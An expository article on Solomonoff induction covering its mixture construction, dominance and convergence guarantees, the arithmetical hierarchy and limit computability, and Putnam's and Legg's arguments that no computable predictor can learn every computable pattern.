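# The computability of Solomonoff induction and what it means for ideal universal learners

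## What Solomonoff induction is and what it promises

Solomonoff induction is a mathematical method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue. It treats every computer program that could have produced the symbols so far as a candidate explanation, and it gives short programs more weight than long ones. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. Although no algorithm can carry out the method, a theorem he published in 1978 guarantees that its predictions approach the true probabilities whenever some algorithm could compute those probabilities.

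Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, start from the tension that researchers treat Solomonoff induction as a gold standard for learning but know that it is incomputable. They measure how incomputable it is, and they require that an ordinary computer be able to at least approximate any such ideal, since otherwise the ideal is useless. How useful an approximation is depends on what Solomonoff induction promises, which rests on a fairly short piece of probability theory.

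### A mixture of three sources

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) describes the task as predicting a growing sequence of 0s and 1s, one symbol at a time. Before each symbol appears, the predictor gives a probability for 0 and for 1. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, Hutter (2005) holds that every induction problem fits this format, including classification and time-series forecasting.

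Suppose a forecaster believes that one of three sources is producing the sequence. The first prints only ones, and the forecaster gives it a weight of 1/2. The second alternates, starting with 1, and has weight 1/4. The third is a fair coin, also with weight 1/4. The probability of any string is the weighted sum of the probabilities that the three sources give it. For the string 1, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. For 11, it is 1/2 + 0 + 1/16 = 9/16, because the alternating source cannot produce 11. The probability that a second 1 follows the first is therefore 9/16 divided by 7/8, or 9/14. The string 111 has probability 17/32, so the probability that a third 1 follows 11 is 17/32 divided by 9/16, or 17/18.

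Dividing in this way has the same effect as updating the three weights by Bayes' rule after each symbol:

| Seen so far | Weight of "all ones" | Weight of "alternating" | Weight of "fair coin" | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7/8 |
| 1 | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 9/14 |
| 11 | 8/9 | 0 | 1/9 | 17/18 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The predicted probability of a 1 falls after the first 1, because the alternating source would produce a 0 next. It recovers once a second 1 rules out that source. A 0 after that rules out every remaining source except the coin.

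Let P(x) be the probability that the mixture gives a string x. P(x) is a sum of three nonnegative terms, so it is at least as large as each of them. For every string x, P(x) is therefore at least 1/4 of the probability that the fair coin gives x, and at least 1/2 of the probability that "all ones" gives x. This property is called *dominance*. Each source has a fixed positive constant such that P(x) is at least that constant times the source's probability for x, and the same constant works for all strings, however long. Nearly everything that advocates claim for Solomonoff's method follows from dominance.

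### From three sources to every program

The weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 are also probabilities of coin-flip results. A machine can read coin flips from a tape and use the first one or two to choose what to print. If the first flip is 0, it prints ones forever. If the first two flips are 10, it prints the alternating sequence. If they are 11, it copies all later flips to its output. The probability that the output begins with 11 is 1/2 (for the program 0) plus 1/16 (for the program 1111, which selects the copying routine and then supplies two ones). The total is again 9/16, because the mixture and the machine describe the same forecaster. In the machine, a random source is a deterministic routine that passes on random input.

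Solomonoff's prior replaces the three-routine machine with one that can run every routine. This machine is a *monotone Turing machine*. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. A monotone one has a read-only input tape and a write-only output tape, each used in one direction only, and a work tape that it can both read and write. It can therefore never erase a symbol it has printed, and it may run forever. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) defines a *universal* monotone machine U using a list of all monotone machines, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. Each machine on the list has a codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another. When U reads the codeword of Tᵢ, it behaves from then on like Tᵢ running on the rest of the input tape.

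Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output of U begins with x when fair coin flips fill the input tape. As a formula,

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where |p| is the length of the program p in bits, and the sum runs over the *minimal* programs whose output begins with x. A program is minimal for x if U prints x after reading it but not after reading only a part of it. Without that restriction the sum would count the same coin flips many times over, since any program that prints x still prints it with further bits behind it. For prediction one takes the ratio M(xy)/M(x), the probability that y comes next after x, exactly as in the small example. This ratio is the *conditional* M. Programs that disagree with x drop out of it and the rest keep their relative weights.

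Unlike the three-source mixture, M includes programs that print a few symbols and then nothing more, either because they stop or because they go on computing for ever without any output. Suppose the small machine is changed so that the program 00 prints ones for ever, while 01 prints 11 and then nothing more. The probability of 11 is still 9/16, or 18/32, but 111 now has probability 9/32 and 110 has 1/32. After 11, the forecast is therefore 1/2 for a 1 and 1/18 for a 0, and the remaining 4/9 is the probability that nothing follows. An assignment in which the probabilities of a string's continuations may add up to less than the probability of the string itself is called a *semimeasure*. In a *measure*, the ordinary case, they always add up to exactly that probability.

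Wood and colleagues prove that the loss is unavoidable. After every string x of length n, the missing fraction of M(x) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the length of the shortest code for n. The proof converts any program whose output begins with x into one that prints only x. It does this by adding a short instruction at the front to run the program until n symbols have appeared and then stop. The new program is longer by the length of that instruction plus the code for n.

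### The same prior as a mixture

The three-routine machine had a second description as a weighted sum of sources, and so has U. Every monotone machine T, when it runs on coin flips, gives each string a probability, and these probabilities form a semimeasure. Every program for U consists of a codeword followed by a program for the machine with that codeword. Wood and colleagues group the programs in the sum for M by their codewords and obtain

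M(x) = Σ 2^(−|codeword of Tᵢ|) · (probability that Tᵢ prints a string beginning with x).

This is a mixture of the semimeasures that arise from monotone machines. Apart from a technical exception for the empty string, these are exactly the *lower semicomputable* semimeasures, whose values can be approximated from below. M is thus a mixture over all lower semicomputable semimeasures, with a positive weight for each. Earlier authors knew that the machine definition and the mixture definition agree up to a constant factor. Wood and colleagues proved the stronger result that the two definitions yield exactly the same set of priors if the universal machine can vary in the first and the weights can vary in the second.

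A sum over deterministic programs also covers all the random sources. Hutter's *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) gives the intuitive reason, which is that random sources are averages of deterministic ones, so a mixture rich enough to contain all the deterministic sources covers the random ones too.

The mixture's weights usually come from *Kolmogorov complexity*. The complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print x and stop. The programs must be self-delimiting, meaning the machine can tell where each one ends from the program alone. A string of a billion zeros has low complexity, while the record of a billion coin flips almost always has a complexity close to a billion. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) extends the notion to sources by defining K(ν) for a semimeasure ν as the complexity of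 its number in a list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures. No self-delimiting program is the beginning of another, so the quantities 2^(−K(ν)) add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights. A source with a 10-bit description then starts with about a thousand times the weight of one with a 20-bit description. M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)), but Hutter warns against using this approximation for prediction. It is too coarse to determine how much more probable a 0 is than a 1 as the next symbol.

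With these weights dominance takes the form

M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x)

for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν and every string x, up to a constant factor that depends on the universal machine and not on ν or x. In the bounds that follow, this factor adds a fixed amount, the same for every source.

### What dominance guarantees

The first guarantee concerns *logarithmic loss*, a standard penalty for forecasts. If a predictor gave probability q to the symbol that then appeared, its loss for that step is −log₂ q bits: nothing for a forecast of certainty that came true, one bit for a forecast of 1/2, about 3.3 bits for a forecast of 1/10. Over a whole sequence the losses add up, and adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. The product of all the conditional probabilities is just the probability of the string. M's total loss on x is therefore −log₂ M(x), that of a rival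 ν is −log₂ ν(x), and taking logarithms on both sides of the dominance inequality gives

loss of M on x ≤ loss of ν on x + K(ν).

The bound on the excess does not depend on the length of the sequence, and it holds for every sequence, not just on average. If the rival's shortest description is 100 bits long, M's excess over it is at most 100 bits, whether the sequence has a thousand symbols or a billion.

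For a computable sequence with no randomness, such as the binary digits of π, this limits the number of wrong guesses. The source assigns the sequence probability 1 and so has no loss, which means M loses at most K(ν) bits over the infinite sequence. Whenever M gives the wrong symbol the higher probability, it gives the right one less than 1/2 and loses more than one bit. With a 100-bit source, M can therefore make at most 100 such errors, plus the constant for the machine.

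Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 extends the guarantee to random sources. Let μ be a computable measure that generates a binary sequence. At each step, compare the probability that M gives to a 1 with the true probability under μ, and square the difference. The expected total of these squares, over all steps to infinity, is at most

(ln 2 / 2) · K(μ),

again up to an additive constant. If the shortest description of μ has 100 bits, the total is about 35.

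The proof has two steps. The first averages the loss bound over the sequences that μ produces and converts it from bits to natural logarithms. This shows that the total expected extra loss of M, compared with a predictor that knows μ, is at most K(μ) · ln 2. The second step uses an elementary inequality, which Hutter quotes as well known in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*. If the true probability of a 1 is y and the forecast is z, the expected extra loss on that symbol is at least 2(y − z)². Summing over all symbols and halving gives the bound. The inequality assumes that the forecasts add up to 1, and those of M add up to less, but we can add the missing probability to the forecast for 0. This leaves the forecast for 1 unchanged and can only lower the extra loss.

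Published sources give different constants for this bound. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, print it as K(μ) · ln √2, which is the same number as above, but they sum the squared errors over both symbols. When forecasts add up to 1, an error on the 1 comes with an equal and opposite error on the 0, so the total doubles and the limit should be K(μ) · ln 2. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give that larger limit for the sum over both symbols. The argument cannot establish the smaller limit for this sum, as a mixture of the 1,024 sequences that begin with ten arbitrary bits and continue with zeros forever shows. Each sequence has a weight of 1/1,024, or ten bits. The mixture forecasts 1/2 for ten steps and is right with certainty afterwards, so its squared errors add up to 2.5 on one symbol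 and 5 on both. The smaller limit is ten bits times half of ln 2, or about 3.5, which is enough for one symbol but too small for both. The bound printed in the 2017 paper therefore appears to be too small by a factor of two. Convergence is unaffected, because any finite limit is enough to prove it.

An infinite sum of squares can be finite only if the squares tend to zero, so M's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1 under μ. With a total of 35, the expected number of steps at which M is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500. But the theorem does not determine when those steps occur, so M may predict well for a very long time and still make some of these errors later. Hutter points out that a textbook claim that the errors shrink faster than 1/t after t steps does not follow, because the errors need not decrease steadily.

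For a mixture of measures in which μ has weight w, Hutter proves a limit on how many more wrong guesses the mixture makes than a predictor that knows μ. If the informed predictor makes E mistakes, the excess is at most of the order of the square root of E. If w is 2^(−100) and the informed predictor makes a million mistakes, his formula allows the mixture fewer than 17,000 extra ones. A 1962 result from David Blackwell and Lester Dubins concerns the distant future. As Leike and Hutter put it, Solomonoff induction converges to the correct belief about any hypothesis, not only about the next symbol.

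All of these limits depend on the choice of universal machine. Putting a translator in front of a program for one universal machine turns it into a program for another, so the two versions of M differ by at most a constant factor in either direction. If the translator is 200 bits long, the second machine adds up to 200 bits to the complexity of every source and up to about 69 to the limit on the squared error. These amounts are fixed, so they stop mattering for the guarantees over an infinite sequence. For a given finite string, however, the choice of machine can make an arbitrarily large difference, because one can design a universal machine that prints any chosen string in response to a very short program. Sterkenburg adds that two versions of M need not converge to the same forecasts on every sequence. Researchers disagree about whether any machine is better justified than the others.

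### The history of the proposal and the claim about induction

Solomonoff's 1964 paper contained several models of prediction. According to Sterkenburg, one of them was the mixture over all computable measures, and Solomonoff already noted that no algorithm could compute it. The same paper introduced the coin-flip definition, though not fully rigorously. Leonid Levin, a student of Andrei Kolmogorov in Moscow, supplied the rigorous framework in a 1970 survey with Alexander Zvonkin and in his 1971 dissertation. This work introduced the semimeasures that can be approximated from below and the mixture over all of them, and proved that the mixture belongs to the same class. Solomonoff published the convergence theorem in 1978. Solomonoff, Kolmogorov (1965) and Gregory Chaitin (1969) arrived at the measure of complexity independently.

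Advocates claim that this result may solve the problem of induction, the question of what justifies any inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. A common Bayesian answer is that an inference is only as good as its prior probabilities, and that nothing justifies those in any absolute sense. For example, a forecaster who considers only three possible sources of the data learns nothing useful if a fourth produced it. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write, in a textbook passage that Sterkenburg quotes, that Solomonoff's proposal "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution", and Leike and Hutter say that it arguably solves the problem.

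Advocates base their case mainly on the breadth of the class. The convergence theorem assumes only that the true source is computable, which Hutter considers a very weak assumption because he takes all valid physical theories to be computable in a probabilistic sense. They also see two old maxims in the formula for M. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the observations, and the sum includes every program that agrees with the data. Ockham's razor is the principle of preferring simpler explanations, and the formula gives shorter programs more weight.

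The standard "no free lunch" objection to universal learners is that if all sequences are equally probable, the past carries no information about the future, and no method predicts better than guessing. *Universal Learning Theory* answers that M also begins from a uniform distribution, but over the inputs of a universal machine rather than its outputs. When coin flips supply the machine's input, regular continuations of its output are much more likely than irregular ones. This answers the objection only for someone who accepts that the uniform distribution should be over programs.

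Sterkenburg is not persuaded that it is harmless to assume the world is computable, because we have no good way to judge whether that assumption is true. He finds a second reading of the guarantees more promising. The loss bound holds on every sequence, including those that no algorithm could generate, and it compares M with rival predictors without referring to a true source. If all the methods that people can use are algorithms, then M does nearly as well as any of them on any data, even if nature is not computable. The difficulty with this reading is that M is not an algorithm, so it is not one of the methods that people can use.

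## Levels of computability, from algorithms to approximation in the limit

For some problems that no algorithm can solve, an algorithm can still produce an endless series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Other problems are harder, and no algorithm can do even this. Computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can do, ranks problems by this kind of difficulty, and Leike and Hutter use the ranking to measure how far Solomonoff's prior is from being computable.

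### The halting problem

The halting problem, which Alan Turing formulated in 1937, is to determine whether any given program will stop on a given input or run forever. No algorithm can do this in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* proves this by contradiction. If an algorithm H always gave the right answer, we could number all programs and write a new program G that takes a number x and uses H to find out whether program x halts on input x. If program x halts, G loops forever. If it does not, G stops. G is itself a program, so it has a number, j. G would then halt on input j if and only if it did not halt on input j. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

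Here, "program n halts" means that program n halts on input 0. Fixing the input does not make the halting problem easier, because a programmer can write any other input into the program itself.

If program n halts, running it for long enough will confirm this, but no amount of running can confirm that it never halts, because at every stage it might still stop later. For example, a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will halt if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so running it for a billion steps without a result does not prove the conjecture.

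A simple algorithm nevertheless arrives at the right answer for every program. It runs program n and outputs "no" after every step until the program halts, and then outputs "yes" forever. If program n halts at step 1,000,000, the algorithm gives 999,999 wrong answers and only right ones after that. If program n never halts, every answer is right. The algorithm changes its answer at most once, but it never marks an answer as final. No algorithm can calculate in advance how long to wait. If one could calculate a number B(n) such that program n either halts within B(n) steps or never halts, running program n for B(n) steps would solve the halting problem.

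Two papers in the March 1965 issue of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* turned this idea into a theory. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, considered algorithms that produce an infinite sequence of guesses, and counted a problem as solved in the limit if the guesses eventually settle on one correct answer. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, asked what happens if a decision procedure may "change its mind" any finite number of times, even if no one can tell whether its current answer is final. He described the sets that such procedures decide as decidable by "empirical" means, and they are now usually called *limit computable*. Someone who always accepts the latest answer will make a finite number of mistakes and end up right, without ever being sure of it. Putnam had already written a report with almost the same title at New York University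 in 1961.

Putnam also asked when the number of changes has a fixed limit. For the halting problem, the limit is one. For the question of whether program a halts and program b does not, it is two, since the answer may change from "no" to "yes" when a halts and back to "no" when b halts. He proved that a set has a single limit for all inputs exactly when it can be built from confirmable sets, such as the set of halting programs, using "and", "or" and "not".

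### Counting quantifiers

"Program n halts" means that there exists a number t such that program n halts within t steps. An algorithm can check any particular t by running the program for t steps, so the difficulty comes entirely from "there exists". The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks problems by how many such phrases, called quantifiers, they need in front of a condition an algorithm can check.

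A set A of natural numbers is Σ⁰ₙ if there is a computable relation η such that

k ∈ A if and only if ∃k₁ ∀k₂ ∃k₃ … η(k, k₁, …, kₙ),

with n quantifiers that alternate between "there exists" (∃) and "for all" (∀), starting with "there exists". A set is Π⁰ₙ if its complement is Σ⁰ₙ, which means that its definition starts with "for all". A set is Δ⁰ₙ if it is both Σ⁰ₙ and Π⁰ₙ. Only alternations count. Two quantifiers of the same kind in a row can merge into one, because a single number can encode a pair of numbers.

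| Class | Form of the definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ⁰₁ | ∃ | Program n halts |
| Π⁰₁ | ∀ | Program n never halts |
| Δ⁰₁ | both ∃ and ∀ | n is a prime number |
| Σ⁰₂ | ∃∀ | Program n halts on only finitely many inputs |
| Π⁰₂ | ∀∃ | Program n halts on every input |
| Δ⁰₂ | both ∃∀ and ∀∃ | Program a halts and program b does not |

The Σ⁰₁ sets are those whose members an algorithm can confirm, and the Π⁰₁ sets are those whose non-members it can confirm. A Δ⁰₁ set is both, so an algorithm can run both searches at once. One of them must succeed, so the Δ⁰₁ sets are those that an algorithm can decide. Emil Post proved this in 1944. Every Σ⁰ₙ set and every Π⁰ₙ set is also Δ⁰ₙ₊₁, and the classes grow strictly larger with every level.

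Putnam's first theorem is that the limit-computable sets are exactly the Δ⁰₂ sets. One half of the proof shows that every limit-computable set is Δ⁰₂. Because the guesses always settle, the final answer is "yes" if and only if there is a stage after which all guesses are "yes", which has the form ∃∀. Equivalently, after every stage there is a later "yes", which has the form ∀∃.

The other half turns the quantifiers into an algorithm. If a set is Δ⁰₂, then both "k is in the set" and "k is not in the set" have the form ∃a ∀b. A *witness* is a number a for which the rest of the statement holds for every b. The algorithm puts the possible witnesses for both statements into one list: 0 for "yes", 0 for "no", 1 for "yes", 1 for "no", and so on. At stage y, it tests the candidates against every b up to y and guesses according to the earliest one that has passed all its tests so far. The guess eventually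 settles on the correct answer, because only that answer has true witnesses, which never fail, and every false candidate fails at some finite stage. Putnam's own construction orders the candidates slightly differently.

Not every problem with two quantifiers is solvable in this way. Suppose some algorithm produced guesses about whether program n halts on every input, and these always settled on the truth. We could then write a program P that, on input m, searches the guesses about P itself from stage m onwards and halts when it finds a "no". P can refer to itself because a theorem Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 allows a program to use its own number. If the guesses about P settle on "yes", then P never finds a "no" when m is large enough, so it fails to halt on those inputs and "yes" is wrong. If they settle on "no", then P finds a "no" on every input, so it always halts and "no" is wrong.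 Therefore no algorithm can produce guesses that settle on the correct answer for every program.

### Oracles and repeated limits

The hierarchy can also be defined using *oracles*, which Turing introduced in 1939. An oracle is a hypothetical device that correctly determines, in a single step, whether any given item belongs to some fixed set. With an oracle for the halting problem, an algorithm can confirm that program n fails to halt on some input. It checks each input in turn with the oracle and stops when it finds one on which n does not halt. Without the oracle, no algorithm can do this for every such program.

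Post's theorem generalises this example. A set is Σ⁰ₙ if and only if an algorithm can confirm its members using an oracle for a hardest Σ⁰ₙ₋₁ set. A Σ⁰ₙ₋₁ set is hardest if an algorithm can translate every Σ⁰ₙ₋₁ question into a question about membership in that set. For n = 2, the halting problem is such a set. Each further alternation of quantifiers therefore requires a stronger oracle.

With the same halting oracle, one can tell when a limit computation has reached its final guess, which is not generally possible from the computation alone. For any stage y, one can write a program that checks the guesses from y onward and halts at the first change. One can then ask the oracle whether this program halts for y = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When the answer is "no", the guess at stage y is final. Putnam notes that the sets with a trial-and-error procedure are exactly those that an algorithm with a halting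 oracle can decide.

Taking limits repeatedly reaches higher levels of the arithmetic hierarchy. For example, to determine whether program n halts on every input, let the guess be 1 if it halts on every input from 0 to m within t steps, and 0 otherwise. As t grows with m fixed, the guess settles on whether the program halts on all inputs up to m. As m then grows, these values converge to 1 if the program halts on every input, and to 0 if it does not. Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975), in *Limiting Recursion and the Arithmetic Hierarchy*, showed that repeated limits characterise every level of the hierarchy except the first. An ordinary computer cannot carry out this double limit, since it would have to complete an infinite run for each m before moving to the next. Leike and Hutter therefore describe limit-computable sets as the highest level that an ordinary Turing machine can approach.

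### From sets to real numbers

The values of M are real numbers, so the hierarchy has to cover functions as well as sets. Leike and Hutter do this by comparing the function with fractions. For a function f from strings to real numbers, they consider the set

{(x, q) : f(x) > q},

where x is a string and q is a rational number. The level of this set in the hierarchy is the level of the function.

If the set is Σ⁰₁, an algorithm can confirm that f(x) exceeds 0.3, then perhaps that it exceeds 0.31, and so on. The largest number confirmed so far is a lower bound that never falls and converges to f(x), so f is *lower semicomputable*. If the set is Π⁰₁, an algorithm can instead confirm that f(x) is not greater than q. This gives an upper bound that never rises and converges to f(x), so f is *upper semicomputable*.

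| Function f | f(x) > q | f(x) < q | What is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computable | Δ⁰₁ | Δ⁰₁ | A value to any accuracy requested |
| Lower semicomputable | Σ⁰₁ | Π⁰₁ | Lower bounds that rise to the value |
| Upper semicomputable | Π⁰₁ | Σ⁰₁ | Upper bounds that fall to the value |
| Limit computable | Δ⁰₂ | Δ⁰₂ | Guesses that converge to the value |
| Σ⁰ₙ-computable | Σ⁰ₙ | Π⁰ₙ | Rising lower bounds, given an oracle for level n − 1 |
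| Π⁰ₙ-computable | Π⁰ₙ | Σ⁰ₙ | Falling upper bounds, given an oracle for level n − 1 |
| Δ⁰ₙ-computable | Δ⁰ₙ | Δ⁰ₙ | Any accuracy, given an oracle for level n − 1 |

For the halting problem, let h(n) be 1 if program n halts and 0 if it does not. The guess for h(n) starts at 0 and can only rise, so h is lower semicomputable, and 1 − h(n) is upper semicomputable. The difference h(a) − h(b) is limit computable but neither lower nor upper semicomputable, since its guesses may rise when program a halts and fall when program b does.

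A function f is limit-computable if there is an algorithm φ whose outputs φ(x, 1), φ(x, 2), … converge to f(x). Leike and Hutter, who require any ideal learner to be limit-computable, compare φ to an *anytime algorithm*, which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer. The answer will be close to the true value if the algorithm runs long enough, but the user does not know how long that is.

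The entries for f(x) > q and f(x) < q are correct as long as f(x) never equals q. If the two can be equal, the comparison can be undecidable even for a simple function. Let f(n) be 1 + 2^(−t) if program n halts at step t, and 1 if it never halts. Running the program for 20 steps gives f(n) to within a millionth, and longer runs give any desired accuracy. But f(n) is greater than 1 exactly when program n halts, so the set {f > q} is not Δ⁰₁ when q = 1, and f is incomputable under a literal reading of the definition.

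Adding √2 to this function makes its values irrational, which removes the ties and makes it computable under the literal definition. The constant −√2 is also computable under that definition, but the sum of the two is the original f, which is not. The sum of two computable functions therefore need not be computable under the literal definition. Defining f as Δ⁰ₙ-computable if both {f > q} and {f < q} are Σ⁰ₙ fixes this. At level 1, an algorithm can then find fractions above and below f(x) that are as close together as one wants, which is the ordinary meaning of computable. Leike and Hutter mention in a footnote that their results also hold under a slightly different definition.

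### Arithmetic and comparison

The proofs about Solomonoff's prior and about agents rely on a lemma on arithmetic. Let f and g be Δ⁰ₙ-computable functions. Then:

- f + g, f − g and f · g are Δ⁰ₙ-computable. So is f/g if g is never zero, and so is log f if f is always positive.
- The set of pairs with f(x) > g(y) is Σ⁰ₙ.
- The set of pairs with f(x) ≥ g(y) is Π⁰ₙ.

The first part means that, for limit-computable functions, one can calculate with the guesses instead of the true values. If the guesses for f and g converge, so do their sums, differences and products. Their quotients also converge if the true divisor is not zero, but the smaller the divisor, the more accurate the guesses have to be. Suppose each guess may be off by 0.01. If the true values are 0.3 and 0.1, the quotient of the guesses can be as high as 0.31/0.09, or about 3.4, instead of 3. If the true values are 0.06 and 0.02,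 the true quotient is still 3, but the quotient of the guesses can be as high as 0.07/0.01, or 7. Because the guesses converge, their errors eventually become small compared with the divisor. Only finitely many guesses for the divisor can be zero, and the algorithm can output anything at those stages. At higher levels the same argument works with an oracle.

The lemma does not extend to lower semicomputable functions. A rising lower bound on g gives no lower bound on f − g or f/g, because both fall as g rises. Lower semicomputable functions are also limit computable, so f/g is limit computable if g is never zero, but in general nothing stronger holds.

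The inequality f(x) > g(y) holds if and only if there exists a fraction q with f(x) > q and g(y) < q. Both conditions on q are Σ⁰ₙ, and the added "there exists" merges with the one they already start with, so f(x) > g(y) is also Σ⁰ₙ. The third part follows because f(x) ≥ g(y) is the negation of g(y) > f(x). Equality is also Π⁰ₙ, because two numbers are equal if each is at least as large as the other.

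For two limit-computable numbers, this makes equality a Π⁰₂ question, whereas guessing can settle only Δ⁰₂ questions. If the numbers are guaranteed to differ, ordinary guessing can find the larger one by naming, at each stage, the number whose current approximation is larger. If the true values are 0.500 and 0.501, the guess remains correct once both approximations stay less than 0.0005 away from them. Without the guarantee, the numbers may be equal, and then the approximations can overtake each other forever.

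Checking whether two numbers' approximations fall within a shrinking margin of each other is not a reliable test of equality, even in the limit. Suppose the test answers "equal" at stage k if the approximations are within 1/k of each other, and "different" otherwise. It eventually gives the right answer for any two numbers that differ. But if the numbers are equal and the gap between their approximations shrinks more slowly, as 1/√k for instance, the test answers "different" at every stage after the first. A wider margin that still shrinks to zero fails in the same way for sequences that converge even more slowly.

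No cleverer rule can succeed in every case, even when comparing a limit-computable number with the constant 1, because an equality test would settle whether a program halts on every input. Let f(n) be 1 − 2^(−m), where m is the first input on which program n does not halt, and let f(n) be 1 if there is no such input. We can approximate f(n) by running program n on more and more inputs for longer and longer, and at each stage taking the first input on which it has not yet halted as the guess for m. These guesses never decrease, so f is limit-computable, and even lower semicomputable. But f(n) equals 1 exactly when program n halts on every input, and by the argument with program P, no sequence of guesses can settle that for all programs.

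The same difficulty arises for an agent that must pick the action with the highest expected reward. Leike and Hutter point out that it is hard to determine whether two actions are equally good, even though choosing between them is easy if they are.

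## Why no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern

No algorithm can learn every computable pattern, as Solomonoff's prior does. Hilary Putnam published the reason in 1963 as an objection to Rudolf Carnap, who wanted an inductive logic that would determine how strongly any body of evidence confirms any hypothesis. *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* (Sterkenburg, 2018) explains that Putnam took the aim of Carnap's project to be a "universal learning machine" and offered a proof that no such machine is possible.

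### Putnam's two conditions

Suppose someone examines objects in a fixed order and writes 1 for each red object and 0 for any other. Putnam required an inductive logic to eventually detect every computable pattern in such a sequence, meaning that after enough symbols, the probability it gives the correct next symbol must rise above 1/2 and stay there. One of his examples was the rule that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. He argued that scientists could establish such a rule, so an adequate reconstruction of their reasoning has to allow for it. He also required the probabilities to be computable, since otherwise the logic would not be a method that anyone could follow.

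No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, there is a program that calculates the predictor's probability for a 1 at each step, prints 0 if that probability is above 1/2, and prints 1 otherwise. The predictor therefore never gives the printed symbol a probability above 1/2. The printed sequence, called the predictor's *adversarial sequence*, is computable because this program computes it, but the predictor never learns it.

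Laplace's rule of succession is a simple example. After n symbols, of which k were ones, it gives a 1 the probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). The program then behaves as follows:

| Seen so far | Probability of a 1 | Symbol printed next | Probability of that symbol | Probability of the whole string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
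| 101 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 | 1/30 |
| 1010 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/60 |
| 10101 | 4/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 1/140 |

The result is the alternating sequence 101010…, which Laplace's rule never learns because it counts the ones and ignores their order.

Adding the alternating sequence to the predictor as a second hypothesis removes this failure but creates another. Suppose the new predictor gives half its weight to Laplace's rule and half to the alternating sequence. Its first probability for a 1 is 3/4, so the program prints 0. This rules out the alternating hypothesis and leaves only Laplace's rule, so the new adversarial sequence is 01101010…, which is 01 followed by the alternating sequence. Adding this sequence as well would give another predictor with its own adversarial sequence.

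Putnam's original proof assumes slightly less than full computability. According to Sterkenburg, Putnam required only that, for any computable pattern, one can calculate how many more symbols following the pattern will raise the probability of its next symbol above 1/2. Given such a predictor, a program can print zeros until the probability of another 0 is above 1/2, then print a 1, and repeat this forever. The resulting sequence is computable, and the predictor gives the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 infinitely often.

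Carnap replied that his published systems did not assume any order among the objects. He also wanted to consider only laws of finite span, in which each symbol depends on a fixed number of symbols immediately before it, and he thought that no physicist would take a law about prime numbers seriously. The two demands are compatible for deterministic laws of finite span. An algorithm can list all such laws and compute a weighted mixture of them, which learns each one. The mixture still has a computable adversarial sequence, but that sequence follows no law of finite span. Carnap's restriction avoids the contradiction but excludes patterns such as the primes.

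Putnam believed that the hypothetico-deductive method could meet both demands. In this method, scientists propose hypotheses over time and predict with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. They will eventually settle on any true computable hypothesis, provided that someone proposes it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kelly, Juhl and Glymour, objects that the method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses, and no algorithm can generate a supply that includes every computable pattern. A Bayesian could form a prior from the same supply and learn just as much, so the conflict between the two demands affects all methods, not only Carnap's.

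### How complex a powerful predictor must be

A computable predictor might still learn all the *simple* patterns. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg worked out how complex such a predictor has to be. His predictors are programs that guess 0 or 1 after every finite string, with no limit on time, memory or data. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. Complexity means Kolmogorov complexity, and K(p) is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses as the predictor p.

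A very simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that consists of a million random bits followed by zeros. The difficulty comes from demanding that one predictor learn *all* sequences up to a given complexity. Legg proves three results about this, each of which holds up to an additive constant that does not depend on n, the predictor or the sequence:

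- For every predictor p, there is a computable sequence of complexity at most K(p) on which p guesses wrong at every step.
- For every n, there is a predictor of complexity at most n + O(log n) that learns every sequence of complexity at most n.
- Every predictor that learns all sequences of complexity at most n has a complexity of at least n.

The sequence in the first result is the adversarial one. A program for this sequence needs only the predictor and a short instruction to reverse each guess, so the program is hardly longer than the predictor. The lower bound follows because a predictor p cannot learn its own adversarial sequence. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its adversarial sequence must be more complex than n, and p is at least about as complex as that sequence.

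For the upper bound, let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print infinite sequences. Legg's predictor has h built in. At each step, it runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel until h of them have printed one symbol more than the data contain. It then predicts the next symbol using the first of these programs whose output agrees with the data. Once the data are long enough, only the h programs with infinite output can print that much, and all those that print a different sequence disagree with the data. For n = 1,000, encoding h takes about 1,021 bits. No algorithm can calculate h from n, because a predictor could then store n instead, in only about log n bits, which would violate the lower bound.

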